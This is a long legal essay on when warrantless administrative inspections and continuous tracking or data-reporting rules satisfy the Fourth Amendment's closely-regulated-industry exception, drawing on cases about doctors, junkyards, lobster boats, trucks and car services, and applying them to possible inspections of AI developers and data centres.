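In October 2013 two investigators from the Texas Medical Board arrived at Joseph Zadeh's medical practice in Euless, Texas, with a subpoena for the immediate production of sixteen patients' records. Two agents of the federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) came with them. Zadeh was out, and his assistant telephoned him and his lawyer while the investigators sat in the waiting room. She handed over the records after the investigators, according to her testimony, then threatened to suspend Zadeh's licence if she did not.

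In *Zadeh v. Robinson*, the Fifth Circuit held that medicine as a whole was not closely regulated (Southwick 2019). It added that even if pain-management clinics were closely regulated and Zadeh ran one, the Texas Medical Board's inspection powers would fail the third *Burger* condition. The board's subpoena law covered only licensed doctors and their medical records, but it did not limit whose records the board could demand. A separate law let the board examine doctors' documents at pain clinics to check compliance with the clinic rules, but it did not say how to choose the clinics. The powers failed because of these gaps in the laws, even though the investigators had spent most of their time in the waiting room and a conference room and left when asked.

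In *Ellis v. Mississippi Department of Health*, the Fifth Circuit (2009) had upheld a Mississippi law on child-care centres that required at least one inspection a year and allowed more whenever the agency thought them necessary. Southwick agreed with that decision but cited it in the investigators' favour, as a case where the law had not clearly limited whom officials could select. The permission for extra visits leaves officials about as free as the Texas laws did. But every centre gets a yearly visit, so an owner has less reason to think an inspector has singled him out. The mining law in *Dewey* had the same advantage.

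*Zadeh* requires more than *Burger* did, because the junkyard law upheld in *Burger* also set no standard for choosing which yards to inspect. Judge Southwick acknowledged that the Fifth Circuit had not previously required a clear limit on whom officials select, and he granted the investigators immunity partly for that reason. A later Fifth Circuit decision, quoted in the case note *CA5*, treats his discussion of the board's discretion as a holding even though the investigators received immunity. Outside the Fifth Circuit, a government could still rely on *Burger*, though *Patel* makes that risky.

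Too many inspections can also violate the Fourth Amendment. *William H. Bruce, III v. Kevin Beary* (Hill, 2007) reports that police in *Turner v. Dammon* (1988) had inspected one bar more than a hundred times. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, said that arrests, crime reports or logged complaints might have made so many visits reasonable. The officers offered only their own assurance that the visits were necessary. The decision depended on the officers' conduct, and a written reason for each extra visit might have protected them.

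### When inspectors may come

Puerto Rico's Treasury Department licenses coin-operated arcade games that may award winners free games but not cash. Some owners convert them into gambling machines. In 2010 a Treasury task force seized machines from a group of licensed owners, who sued. The owners said agents came without warrants, sometimes when shops were closed, and looked inside machines even when the licenses were in order.

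In *Rivera-Corraliza v. Puig-Morales*, the owners argued that Puerto Rico's law set no limit on the hours when agents could inspect, and Thompson (2015) could not find one. Other courts had accepted loose limits, such as "regular and usual business hours" for junkyards, "all reasonable times" for gun dealers and "all reasonable hours" for drug-storage businesses in Rhode Island. Puerto Rico's statutes and regulations apparently had no similar wording.

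A law may leave inspection hours open if fixed hours would make inspections unworkable. *United States v. Ponce-Aldona* (Anderson, 2009) upheld inspections of commercial trucks at any hour. Trucks run day and night, so a driver could avoid a daytime inspection by travelling after dark. A data centre also runs all night, but it stays in one place, so a business-hours rule would hinder inspectors much less.

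Thompson asked whether the gambling problem was confined to business hours, which neither the parties nor the trial judge had addressed. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Puerto Rico, therefore threw out the judgment for the officials on the search claim and sent the claim back to the trial court. It did not decide whether the inspection scheme was valid.

A law should also make clear whether inspectors can arrive unannounced. The Texas rule in *Zadeh* normally gave doctors fourteen days to produce records, or less if the matter was urgent or the records might disappear. The statute in *Beck* (2000), an earlier case about a Texas dentist, required no prior notice and let inspectors come at reasonable times once they had stated their purpose and shown their credentials. Southwick concluded that an on-the-spot search like the one at Zadeh's office needs authority like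 that in *Beck*. Judge Willett, who would have denied the investigators immunity, wrote that a law must give "notice that no notice is necessary".

### Where inspectors may go

Forty sheriff's deputies in SWAT gear and black ski masks stormed Club Retro, a Louisiana nightclub, with shotguns, assault rifles and pistols drawn, according to Courthouse News. They had no warrant. The sheriff's office said it wanted to expose drug use, underage drinking and fire-code violations. The deputies searched the attic, and one broke down the door of a private apartment. They took the children in the apartment to the bar to photograph them, according to a passage from the court's opinion quoted in *Has Patel Swallowed Burger?*.

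In *Club Retro LLC, et al v. Hilton, et al* (2009), the deputies defended their raid on a club as an inspection. The Fifth Circuit took the club's allegations as true and rejected that defence. Reason summarised the decision as a ruling against the use of SWAT teams for regulatory searches. Willett later read it as resting partly on the law, which gave owners notice of periodic checks of fire safety and alcohol sales but not of anything like a raid. But the main problem was the deputies' conduct. A fire inspector might have good reason to look in an attic, but checking a liquor licence doesn't require breaking into an apartment. The court also reversed parts of an earlier ruling that had favoured the club.

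### What inspectors may examine, copy or take

In January 2001 a customer told the sheriff's office in Orange County, Florida, that the identification numbers on a car he had bought from William Bruce did not match. Bruce ran a body shop and salvage yard. Florida law let officers inspect such businesses without a warrant during business hours, to look for stolen vehicles, check titles and registrations, and examine wrecked vehicles and required records. About twenty officers, some in SWAT uniforms, entered with guns drawn. They blocked the exits, lined the employees up along a fence, and searched pockets and purses. One of them told Bruce they had come for an administrative records check.

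In the afternoon the officers searched every file, including tax and accounting records, and the office computer. They inspected more than 150 vehicles and cut some open with chain saws. At about six o'clock one of them obtained a search warrant based on what they had found, and they removed seven pallets of property, including the employees' tools. Two vans reported stolen were at the yard because their owners had not paid for repairs. The office manager said that when she offered the paperwork, an officer threw it on the ground. Prosecutors dropped all the charges.

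Bruce did not challenge the Florida statute. Hill found that the way the officers carried out the inspection violated the Fourth Amendment, assuming that Bruce's evidence was true. They were authorized to inspect vehicles, titles and related records, but not to hold employees for most of a day. The office manager remembered an earlier inspection in which two polite men looked at some records and left after about fifteen minutes. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, denied the officers immunity and sent the case back for trial. The warrant might not help them, because evidence from an unlawful inspection cannot justify a later seizure.

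Smaller excesses can be unlawful too. Among the cases Hill surveyed, one court ruled against officers who took a steel drum of old metal parts under a law that covered only vehicles, titles and registrations. Another ruled against an officer who searched a trucker's briefcase during a roadside inspection. But the Tenth Circuit allowed a search of an employee's toolbox at a car business because officers reasonably suspected that it held something relevant to the inspection.

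Courts have also disagreed about searching workers. A Virginia court did not let inspectors search miners for smoking materials, while the Second Circuit, in the Yonkers racetrack case, allowed pat-downs for drugs and syringes that could be used on horses. These rulings are hard to reconcile, since smoking in a gassy mine is surely more dangerous than doping a horse.

A broadly worded inspection law can be constitutional if it covers what inspectors actually do. The Rhode Island drug law let them enter to find out whether anyone was violating its provisions, and expressly let them take samples. Puerto Rico's rules gave machine owners notice that agents could examine licences, records and taxable assets, but Thompson saw nothing explaining whether agents could open a machine or how they should inspect one. She warned that without such a rule the scheme would lack even minimal specificity.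 The task force had no manual, though its agents took an eight-hour course. The owners said they later found their machines broken, and the officials blamed a burglary at the warehouse.

Few of these decisions discuss copying separately. The officers in *Burger* copied identification numbers, and the Texas rule in *Zadeh* expressly let the board ask for copies. A law that only lets an inspector "examine" a record could lead to a dispute over whether he may also take a copy. This hardly matters in a junkyard, but an AI developer's model is a set of files, and copying them could harm the developer more than the inspection itself.

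### What happens when an owner refuses

The New York junkyard law made refusal a misdemeanour, and a dismantler who failed to produce the required records could also lose his licence. Puerto Rico made it a felony to prevent an inspection and allowed the Treasury to revoke the owner's licence. The mining law in *Dewey* let the government ask a court for an injunction. Each of these measures puts pressure on the owner without letting the inspector break in.

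Inspectors are in the weakest position when they use force without clear authority. The agents in *Colonnade* lost because Congress had made refusal punishable by a fine and had not authorised forced entry. According to the Puerto Rico owners, Treasury agents broke the locks of machines that owners would not open, on the word of the task force's leader. Two outside lawyers had approved the practice. *Colonnade* is strong authority against the practice, because Puerto Rico had made refusal a crime and the officials had pointed to no rule that allowed agents to open machines by force. But Thompson left the search claim to the trial court, and *Colonnade* did not decide whether a statute expressly allowing force would be constitutional.

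The consequence of refusing an inspection determines who decides whether the owner's objection is valid. If inspectors can use force, they decide it themselves. If refusal instead brings a penalty, a supervisor, a prosecutor or a judge may have time to consider the objection. But a severe enough penalty can make the owner give in before that happens. Zadeh's assistant gave way when she heard that he might lose his licence, though no judge had looked at the subpoena. For an ordinary business, that violates the Fourth Amendment because the owner is entitled to precompliance review. In a closely regulated industry, the government may punish refusal without offering review first, as New York did in *Burger*, provided the inspection law is valid.

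An injunction gives the owner the best protection, since a judge hears both sides before anyone enters, but it also gives a dishonest owner time to hide violations. If the regulator instead suspends the licence until the owner lets inspectors in, it avoids forced entry and stops the licensed activity in the meantime. But a suspension can ruin a business faster than a fine, so the owner has a strong claim to a prompt hearing.

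### Regulation with the same aim as the criminal law

The New York Court of Appeals had ruled for Burger because it thought the inspections served only to find stolen property. It reasoned that officers could examine a yard's stock even if the dismantler had no police book, so they might have no records to compare it with. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument.

Blackmun wrote that a state may address the same problem through both regulation and criminal law. Criminal law punishes people for particular acts, whereas regulation sets rules for how a business operates and lets officials check compliance. The two may share an ultimate purpose but have different immediate aims. New York's immediate aims were to ensure that dismantlers were honest and that vehicles and parts could be traced. Blackmun cited official memoranda and letters from 1973 and 1979 that described these aims. He added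 that a proper inspection remains proper if it turns up evidence of other crimes, and that police officers may carry it out because many states cannot afford a specialised agency for every scheme.

He also thought the missing police book should not have ended the inspection. Otherwise a dishonest dismantler could avoid a check of his stock by keeping no records, while one who kept records would face the fuller search.

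Brennan, joined on this issue only by Marshall, answered that the officers could find only evidence of crime by searching further. Before they copied any numbers, Burger had told them that he had neither a licence nor a police book, and by then he had broken every rule in the regulatory scheme. He had no registration for the state to revoke, and no regulatory provision prohibited the possession of stolen parts. Brennan compared the officers to fire investigators, who need a criminal warrant to search the rest of a building once they know where and how the fire started.

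Brennan was right about what remained to be found, but his rule would give a registered dismantler less protection than an unregistered one. He conceded that the inspection would have had a regulatory purpose if Burger had been registered, because the state could then have revoked his registration for possessing stolen parts. This difference in protection is less odd than it looks, since Burger had just admitted to operating without registration, which was a felony. If that admission gave the officers probable cause to search for stolen cars, they could have asked for a criminal warrant.

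The New York Court of Appeals kept to its earlier view in 1992, relying on the state constitution. In *People v. Keta*, decided with *People v. Scott*, it held that police could not use the junkyard law to search for stolen goods without a warrant. State officials inspecting AI companies in New York would have to satisfy this stricter rule, but federal inspectors would not.

### The purpose of the programme and the motive of the inspector

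The U.S. Supreme Court later looked more closely at programmatic purpose in cases about searches without individual suspicion. Programmatic purpose is the government's reason for setting up and running a scheme of searches, as distinct from what one officer hopes to find. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), police stopped cars at checkpoints to look for illegal drugs. The Court held the programme unconstitutional because its primary purpose was to detect ordinary crime. The secondary purposes the city cited, checking licences and catching drunk drivers, did not make the checkpoints lawful.

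In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave positive results to the police. The city's ultimate goal was to get the women into treatment, but the Court ruled against the city because the immediate objective was to produce evidence for the police, who had helped design the programme.

An individual officer's motive normally doesn't matter when he has probable cause, because the same facts justify the search whatever he is thinking. An inspection programme needs no suspicion about a particular owner, so courts examine why the programme exists. A mine inspector who dislikes an operator can still make a visit the law requires, but a programme designed to gather evidence for prosecutors is unlawful even if every inspector believes in the regulations.

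*Burger* and *Ferguson* both distinguish immediate aims from ultimate ones, but they are hard to reconcile. In *Burger*, officers from an auto-crimes unit ran identification numbers through a police computer, which looks much like producing evidence for the police. The U.S. Supreme Court has not overruled *Burger*, and *Edmond* treats properly limited administrative inspections as a separate, accepted kind of search.

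Lower courts often apply a more lenient test than the one in *Edmond*, asking whether officials searched solely for evidence of crime. A DEA investigator told the Texas board that he needed to review Zadeh's patient files for a criminal case, and the board then opened its own investigation. Southwick still found no pretext, because the board later took administrative action against Zadeh for running an unregistered pain clinic. An agency can usually point to some regulatory result, so this test gives owners little protection. Asking whether the search's primary purpose was to find evidence of crime would limit agencies more.

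Hill went further and suggested that the officers could be liable if they had meant to drive Bruce out of business. One of them had testified that he intended to shut down a "chop shop", a yard that takes stolen cars apart. Hill's suggestion comes close to judging an individual's motive, and *Edmond* is weak support for it because the Court there considered only the programme's purpose. Hill also mentioned evidence that was easier to judge objectively: the officers took nearly everything, showed no interest in proof of ownership, and did not return all of it after a court ordered them to.

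The judges in Bruce's case also disagreed about how much suspicion officers may have before they need a criminal warrant. Hill thought a warrant must become necessary at some level of suspicion, though one customer's complaint had not reached it. Judge Carnes called this illogical, since it would let officers inspect an honest salvage yard but not one they had good reason to think was full of stolen cars. He relied on *United States v. Villamonte-Marquez* (1983), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that customs officers could board a sailboat to inspect its papers even though they were acting on a tip about marijuana.

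Carnes was right that suspicion should not protect an owner from a routine inspection. But a warrant requires a magistrate to decide whether officers may search, and it defines what they may look for. Officers who already have probable cause can usually get one. If they use the inspection law instead, they should at least stay within its limits.

Limits on scope also apply when officials seek an administrative warrant. In May 2025, immigration officials asked a federal magistrate judge in Texas for an administrative warrant to search locked rooms at a business and seize people without lawful status. The judge refused, according to Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use of Administrative Inspection Warrant*. Arnold & Porter's *People Are Not Documents* (2025) reports that he also reminded the government that an administrative warrant must be as particular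 as a criminal one.

### How an inspection can become an unlawful search

Suppose that data centres are closely regulated and a valid federal law requires inspectors to visit each one twice a year, during business hours. The law lets them compare the serial numbers of AI chips with a register that the provider must keep, and copy entries from the register. One morning, an inspector arrives for the second visit of the year with a federal agent who investigates chip smuggling.

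The inspectors scan the chips in the first hall and find that 64 on the register are missing. So far the inspection is lawful, even with the agent present, because the visit was due and the check is the one the law describes. The inspectors may copy the entries for the missing chips, and a prosecutor may use them. In the second hall, the manager cannot produce the register. Under the majority's view in *Burger*, the inspectors may still record the chips there, since a provider should not be able to prevent a check by failing to keep records.

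The agent then opens the manager's desk and reads messages on the manager's laptop, hoping to find out who bought the missing chips. This search is unlawful because the desk and the messages are neither chips nor register entries, and he is now looking for evidence against a suspect. The inspector may go on counting, but the agent should have taken the count to a magistrate and asked for a criminal warrant. A court would probably admit the count and exclude the messages. If he had used the messages to get a warrant, its validity would depend on whether the missing chips and the other lawfully obtained evidence were enough for probable cause without them.

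## Continuous tracking and compulsory data reporting

Under the liquor, gun, mine and junkyard laws, officials visited a business for a limited time. Some newer rules instead require businesses to install a tracking device or file electronic records on a schedule, so the government gets information without a visit. The Supreme Court wrote the *Burger* test with visits in mind, and its third condition requires a law to limit their time, place and scope. Lower courts have since applied the test to lobster boats, trucks and hired cars, where monitoring may be continuous.

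### The lobster boats of Maine

In March 2022 the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission, through which the coastal states manage fish stocks together, told its member states to put electronic trackers on the boats of lobstermen who hold federal permits. The commission mainly wanted to keep North Atlantic right whales from getting tangled in fishing lines, but it also wanted better data for estimating lobster stocks, planning offshore energy projects and enforcing fishing rules far from shore. Maine adopted its version in September 2023. The rule covers about 1,200 lobstermen there, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026).

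The tracker records a boat's position once a minute while it is moving and once every six hours while it is moored or docked, as Maine's lawyers explain (Frey, Wright and Dafoe, in *Brief in Opposition*). The commission needed the one-minute rate to tell hauling traps from travelling and to estimate how many traps hang on each line. The tracker must stay on whenever the boat is in the water, even if the owner is fishing for something other than lobster or taking his family out. He may unplug it from outside power at a mooring, and may leave it off while it needs repair or the boat is ashore for a long period. The lobstermen feared that the device could also record sound, but the trial court found that their own documents contradicted this. An owner who breaks the rule risks a fine of at least $100 and suspension of his licence.

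Frank Thompson and four other lobstermen sued in January 2024. In the trial court, Maine conceded that the tracking was a search, partly because the device physically intrudes on the boat, and the lobstermen conceded that lobstering is closely regulated and that Maine has a substantial interest in protecting the fishery. The judge dismissed their case but encouraged them to appeal so that a higher court could give an authoritative answer.

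Only Frank Thompson did so, and the First Circuit ruled against him in November 2025 in *Thompson v. Wilson*. Judge Thompson, who had also written the decision on Puerto Rico's arcade machines, wrote the opinion. Frank Thompson wanted to argue that lobstering was not closely regulated, but she held him to his earlier concession that it was. The court therefore assumed the point without deciding it, so another lobsterman could still contest it and might ask what danger lobstering poses to the public.

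He also argued that some searches are so intrusive that no exception can justify them, and compared the rule to the colonial writs of assistance. Judge Thompson answered that in a closely regulated industry the *Burger* test alone determines whether a search is reasonable, so courts do not weigh privacy again after applying it. Any objection to constant tracking must therefore fall under one of the test's three conditions, and the lobsterman had already conceded the first.

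### How the First Circuit applied the other two conditions

On the second condition, the lobsterman argued that after *Patel* a "necessary" search meant something like the least intrusive one that would work. He suggested that Maine could track boats only in federal waters or record their positions less often. Judge Thompson disagreed. In her view, the government must show that it needs to search without a warrant, but its method need only reasonably serve its purpose. In *Patel*, the Supreme Court had not asked whether the Los Angeles police could have requested hotel registers by email. The lobsterman's alternatives would also have been warrantless searches, and he had not argued that Maine could manage with warrants.

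Her reading fits the wording of *Burger*, which requires "warrantless inspections" to be necessary. But the usual reason for doing without a warrant is to preserve surprise, which doesn't apply to a tracker that an owner installs on his own boat. Maine's reason was accuracy, since the data might have gaps if lobstermen switched their trackers on and off or reported their own movements. That explains why Maine wanted continuous tracking, but not why it could not get a warrant first. A magistrate could in principle issue one administrative warrant for the whole fleet, much as *Camara* allows for a neighbourhood. The best answer is that such a warrant would add little to a rule that already treats every boat alike, but whether that is true depends on the third condition.

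In that case, the lobsterman accepted that the rule gave him notice and did not claim that it let officials search as they pleased. He objected that it had no real limit on time or scope. Judge Thompson recognised that earlier cases had involved occasional visits by inspectors, and wrote that the difference "cuts both ways". Tracking involves no judgement calls, so it removes the risk that an inspector will exceed their authority, but it makes the search continuous.

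She found the timing acceptable because lobstermen may haul their traps at any hour, subject to seasonal and weekend restrictions. She compared them to truckers, whom officials may inspect at any hour. As for scope, the tracker reports only time and position, and the rule does not let anyone search the boat.

The comparison with trucks supports inspection at any hour, but continuous tracking goes further. Officers who stop a truck at three in the morning will usually find the driver working, while a continuous tracker also records a lobsterman's family outings. Maine had a practical reason to track private trips as well as fishing trips, since an owner who could switch the device off for private trips could also switch it off to fish undetected. But the court accepted that reason on a motion to dismiss, before either side had produced evidence of how often owners would do this or whether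 a less intrusive device could detect it.

### Whether *Jones* and *Carpenter* limit inspection laws

In March 2026, the lobsterman asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The docket for *No. 25-1105* (2026) lists briefs from the American Farm Bureau Federation, the Manhattan Institute and others. Maine at first waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response in June, which usually means that at least one justice wants to consider the petition more closely.

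The two sides disagreed about the Supreme Court's decisions on tracking. *Jones* involved a tracking device on a car. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police also conduct a search when they obtain detailed records of a suspect's movements from his phone company. Judge Thompson had thought a direct comparison with the Maine rule fell short because both were criminal cases.

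Frey and colleagues argued for Maine that *Jones* and *Carpenter* explain what counts as a search, and so could not change the *Burger* test, which courts apply only after finding one. Maine had conceded that there was a search, so that question was already settled. They added that the lobsterman had never used the word "trespass" in his appeal briefs, though his case now centred on it.

The lobsterman's lawyers (Garrison, Gilliam and colleagues, in *Petitioner's Reply Brief*) replied that the same principles determine whether a search is reasonable. According to *Jones*, the Amendment must give at least as much protection as it did when it was adopted, and in *Carpenter* the Court looked to what people regarded as an unreasonable search at the time of adoption. They argued that a judge who has found a trespass should take it into account when deciding whether the government may repeat it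 every minute.

They also claimed that other appeals courts already took this approach. In *Rush v. Obledo* (1985), the Ninth Circuit let officials inspect family day-care homes without a warrant, but only while the homes were operating as day-cares and only in the areas children could use. In *Taylor v. City of Saginaw* (2021), the Sixth Circuit ruled against a city whose parking officers chalked tyres, noting that the exception for regulated business "applies to industries, not objects". Maine answered that the *Taylor* court never reached the *Burger* test, because parking is not a closely regulated industry, and that *Rush* was an ordinary application of what became the third condition. It also said that a boat differs from a home because officers may board a boat at any time without suspicion.

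Maine was right about *Taylor*, and probably right that *Jones* does not add a separate trespass test to *Burger*. Its answer to *Rush* is weaker. Officers who board a boat see what is on it at that moment, while a tracker records everywhere the boat has been. Like the day-care home, the lobsterman's boat is a business for part of the day and private property for the rest, a distinction the Ninth Circuit thought important. A court could give that distinction weight under the third condition without creating new doctrine.

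The same goes for *Carpenter*. *Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (Bershteyn, Drylewski and colleagues, 2026), written for a car service in New York, quotes *Carpenter*'s description of location records as "an intimate window into a person's life". If that is why collecting the records is a search, it also bears on how intrusive the search is and how tightly the law should limit it. Setting *Carpenter* aside because it was a criminal case is also hard to reconcile with *Camara*, which protects people who are not suspected of a crime.

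On October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case, ABC News reported. The refusal did not decide who was right, so the First Circuit's decision binds only the federal courts in that circuit, which covers most of New England and Puerto Rico. The Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* warns that any agency could copy Maine's approach and impose tracking with no judge involved and no end date. That is possible, but the agency would first have to show that its industry was closely regulated, which Maine never had to do.

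### Charter boats in the Gulf of Mexico

*Mexican Gulf Fishing* is the decision most often contrasted with *Thompson*. The Fifth Circuit struck down the federal rule requiring charter boats to carry devices that continuously reported their location, even when the owners took the boats out without paying customers.

The Fifth Circuit held that the federal fisheries statute did not authorise the tracking requirement. It also held that the agency had broken the rules for making regulations, because it had not properly answered Fourth Amendment objections or justified the cost of the devices. The court added that the rule very likely violated the Fourth Amendment, treating charter fishing as a separate industry that was not closely regulated. Because the two holdings were enough to decide the case, other judges may find the Fourth Amendment reasoning persuasive but need not follow it as a holding.

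The two decisions therefore conflict less than their results suggest. The Fifth Circuit doubted that charter fishing was closely regulated, while the First Circuit assumed that lobstering was. If Maine's lobstermen had not conceded this, Judge Thompson would have faced much the same question as the Fifth Circuit. She cited *Mexican Gulf Fishing* only on whether *Patel* had changed the standard for deciding which industries are closely regulated, and she left that question open.

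The grounds on which the government lost also matter when drafting a tracking law, because a court may read an agency's general power to require equipment narrowly when the equipment transmits data about its owner. Congress can remove that objection by expressly authorising the tracking, but the Fourth Amendment objection would remain.

### Electronic logs in trucks

Federal law has limited truckers' working hours since the 1930s. Drivers long recorded their hours on paper, and those records were easy to falsify. In 2015 the Department of Transportation required most long-distance trucks to carry an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association argued that the requirement was an unreasonable search. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the *Burger* test in 2016 and upheld the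 rule.

The industry's danger was easy to show. Bershteyn and colleagues, who want to distinguish the case from their own, write that members of Congress were complaining as early as 1935 of "truckathons", in which employers made drivers work 18 to 20 hours at a stretch. Congress later ordered the Department to require the devices, so the Department did not have to infer its authority as it had with charter boats.

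The rule was also drafted to collect little data. A device records the truck's position about once an hour and whenever the driver starts or stops the engine. The position is accurate only to within about a mile, or about ten miles on personal trips, and the device does not have to send it to the government in real time. The log stays with the driver and the company until an official asks for it at the roadside or in an audit, and Congress limited the Department's use of the data to enforcing its safety rules. The log shows an inspector whether the driver has rested enough, as a paper log did if the driver filled it in honestly.

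The Seventh Circuit and the First Circuit also differed on which act was the search. Judge Thompson noted in a footnote that both sides in the Maine case agreed that the search took place through the tracker itself, whereas the Seventh Circuit had treated an official's later examination of the data as the search. A truck driver faces an occasional inspection of an unusually reliable record if reading the log is the search, but a search that lasts as long as he drives if recording is. The first description fits the truck rule better, because no official has the information until he inspects the device, but in Maine the positions go straight into a fisheries database.

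The New York Court of Appeals upheld the state's version of the truck rule in 2023. The decision is somewhat significant because in *Keta* the same court had refused to follow *Burger*. Unlike the junkyard searches, the logging rule helped enforce limits on driving hours, and the device recorded the same information in every truck. A programme can evidently satisfy even this stricter court if it has a genuine regulatory purpose and leaves officials little discretion.

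### Monthly trip records in New York

New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission has regulated car services' trip records since 1997. At first, companies kept the records for six months, and officials could inspect them during business hours, much as Los Angeles police could inspect hotel registers. In 2014 the commission began requiring companies to submit their pickup records, and in 2017 it added drop-offs as part of a set of rules against driver fatigue. Companies must now hand over all of this information without waiting for an official to request it.

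Each monthly file lists every trip, with the time and place of pickup and drop-off and the licence numbers of the driver and the car, but not passengers' names. A company may give the place as a street address or as coordinates to five decimal places, which is accurate to about three feet. For a pickup at an intersection or an airport, it may give just the name. Late or inaccurate records can lead to fines of $100 to $500 for each violation and the suspension of a licence. Uber and other high-volume services report under separate rules.

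Wheely, a luxury car service, sued in February 2026, a few weeks before it began carrying passengers in New York. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the city on April 10. She also rejected claims under the First Amendment and the federal Stored Communications Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026).

Bershteyn and colleagues, who represent Wheely, describe her reasoning in their appeal brief. She accepted that the company had an interest in keeping its trip data confidential, which was enough for the Fourth Amendment to apply. But she held that hired cars were a closely regulated industry, citing the scope and age of the rules and the fact that passengers often ride alone, at any hour, with a driver they do not know. She found that the reporting rules met the *Burger* test because they served passenger safety, driver accountability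 and consumer protection.

She also relied on earlier decisions about taxis. SDNY Blog's *Judge Forrest Rejects Fourth Amendment Challenge to Taxi GPS Collection* describes one in which a cab driver had no reasonable expectation of privacy in location data that the city collected, because local law required it and drivers had once written the same information on paper trip sheets. That reasoning suits a digital version of an old record, but it helps the city less here because car services once kept their records on their own premises and never had to report where a passenger got out.

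Wheely challenges each step on appeal. Its lawyers point out that hotel guests also entrust their safety to strangers, while asleep, and that in *Patel* the Supreme Court did not think this made hotels dangerous. They report 0.68 complaints per 100,000 trips in 2025, and quote the commission's own statement that almost none of its drivers work excessive hours. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its *Amicus Brief* (2026), also argues that the judge read the exception too broadly. The comparison with hotels is strong. The city's best reply is that driving itself injures people, unlike renting out rooms, but then it should have to show that hired cars are more dangerous than other traffic.

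The second objection is that the rules collect more data than their purpose requires. To find tired drivers, the commission needs to know who drove and for how long, which it can work out from licence numbers and trip times without the passenger's exact drop-off location. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026), a privacy group, makes the same point. The commission had said that drop-off locations would help it check the accuracy of records, investigate complaints and support enforcement on the street. Those are real uses, though the commission could investigate a complaint about one trip using only that trip's record.

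If the Second Circuit follows *Thompson*, this objection will be weak under the second condition, because the method would only need to reasonably serve the city's purpose. The objection is stronger under the third condition, because a list of permitted data fields limits scope only if someone has asked why each field is included. Otherwise, an agency could satisfy the condition with a very long list.

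### The alternative ruling on precompliance review

Judge McMahon added that the city would win even if hired cars were not closely regulated. Ordinary businesses are entitled to precompliance review, and she thought Wheely could get it through an Article 78 proceeding, a lawsuit in which New York courts review state and city agencies' decisions.

Bershteyn and colleagues answer that this review comes too late. They say a company cannot bring the proceeding until it has refused to file, received a citation and exhausted its appeals within the agency, and that by then the next month's records are due and fines have begun to accumulate. They cite a January 2015 news report that the city had suspended all but one of Uber's local bases for failing to supply trip data.

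Their argument is hard to answer after *Patel*. The Los Angeles motel owners also could and did sue, yet the Supreme Court held that the ordinance gave them no chance for precompliance review. If the general right to take an agency to court were enough, they should have lost. The city can respond that its demand is less abrupt. The motel owners had to hand over the register as soon as an officer asked for it, whereas a car service knows months ahead what it must file and when, and one lawsuit can settle the matter for every later month. But a lawsuit spares the company the choice between filing and paying a penalty only if a court suspends the rules in the meantime. A Second Circuit judge briefly suspended them on April 23. On May 28 a panel declined to block them for the rest of the appeal, though it agreed to hear the case quickly.

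Some of Wheely's supporters make a broader argument than they need. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Tells Second Circuit* (2026) fairly compares the monthly filings to administrative subpoenas, but then claims that such subpoenas are unconstitutional unless a court approves them first. The Supreme Court rejected that view in *Lone Steer* because the business could object before facing a penalty.

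The appeal was still pending in August 2026, when *Privacy 'an asymmetrical risk' for the rich* (Giannotti, 2026) reported that Wheely's chief executive was prepared to go to the Supreme Court.

### Whether automatic collection confines officials

| Rule and decision | How the government gets the data | Detail of location | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks, Seventh Circuit (2016) | An official inspects a log that the driver or company keeps | About a mile; about ten miles on personal trips | Upheld |
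| Charter boats, Fifth Circuit (2023) | The device sends it continuously | The boat's position, including on private trips | Struck down, mainly on other grounds |
| Lobster boats, First Circuit (2025) | The device sends it automatically | The boat's position every minute under way, including on private trips | Upheld, with membership conceded |
| Hired cars, federal trial court in New York (2026) | The company files it every month | Street address, or coordinates to about three feet | Upheld; on appeal |

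On one reading of the third condition, automatic collection meets it better than visits do. Brennan feared that officers would single out one owner under the junkyard law, but a tracker cannot do this because it reports on every boat at the same rate. Marshall valued regular inspections in *Dewey*, and a tracker reports every minute. For the same reason, the lobsterman's comparison with the writs of assistance is not quite right, since people hated the writs largely because customs officers could choose whom to search.

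The opposing reading emphasizes that a warrant not only restrains the official but also limits how much of a person's life he may examine. An inspector who sat in every shop in a city from opening to closing time would be treating the owners equally, but few people would call his visits limited in time. On this view, a rule that removes all discretion by searching everyone all the time fails to replace one of the protections a warrant provides.

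The first reading is right about collection, but it does not account for how officials can use the records later. An official can search the database for one lobsterman or driver on any day, and that person may never find out. The tracker took the choice of target away from the inspector, but anyone who can search the data now has that choice. Maine law keeps fisheries data confidential, but Judge Thompson did not examine what officials could do with the positions later, because both sides had treated the tracker itself as the search. The question is more pressing in New York, where, according to Bershteyn and colleagues, the commission admitted giving trip data to other government authorities 42 times, 13 of them without a subpoena or warrant. Passengers also have an interest in how trip data is used, which *Chatrie* may strengthen, and they never entered a regulated trade.

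Automatic collection should therefore satisfy the third condition only if the law also limits what is collected and who may use it. The truck rule does this fairly well, by blurring the location, leaving the log with the company and restricting what the government may do with it. The Maine rule collects very little about each boat, but does so constantly, whatever the boat is doing. New York's rules are the hardest to defend, since they gather precise records about people outside the industry for a purpose that mostly requires records of time. A device that reported only an AI chip's location would be easier to defend on this ground than one that reported what customers ran on the chip.

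## Whether AI development and computing services would count as closely regulated

The Supreme Court has never decided whether training AI models or renting out computing power is a closely regulated business. AI companies could fall into the category in either of two ways. The rules that already apply to them might be enough, or Congress might pass a licensing law that makes them closely regulated. The argument that Congress could do this has four premises:

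1. A new industry can be closely regulated if its regulation is pervasive.
2. Frontier AI poses a clear and significant risk to the public.
3. AI companies would know that they were subject to inspection.
4. The statute that authorises the inspections may itself supply the pervasive regulation.

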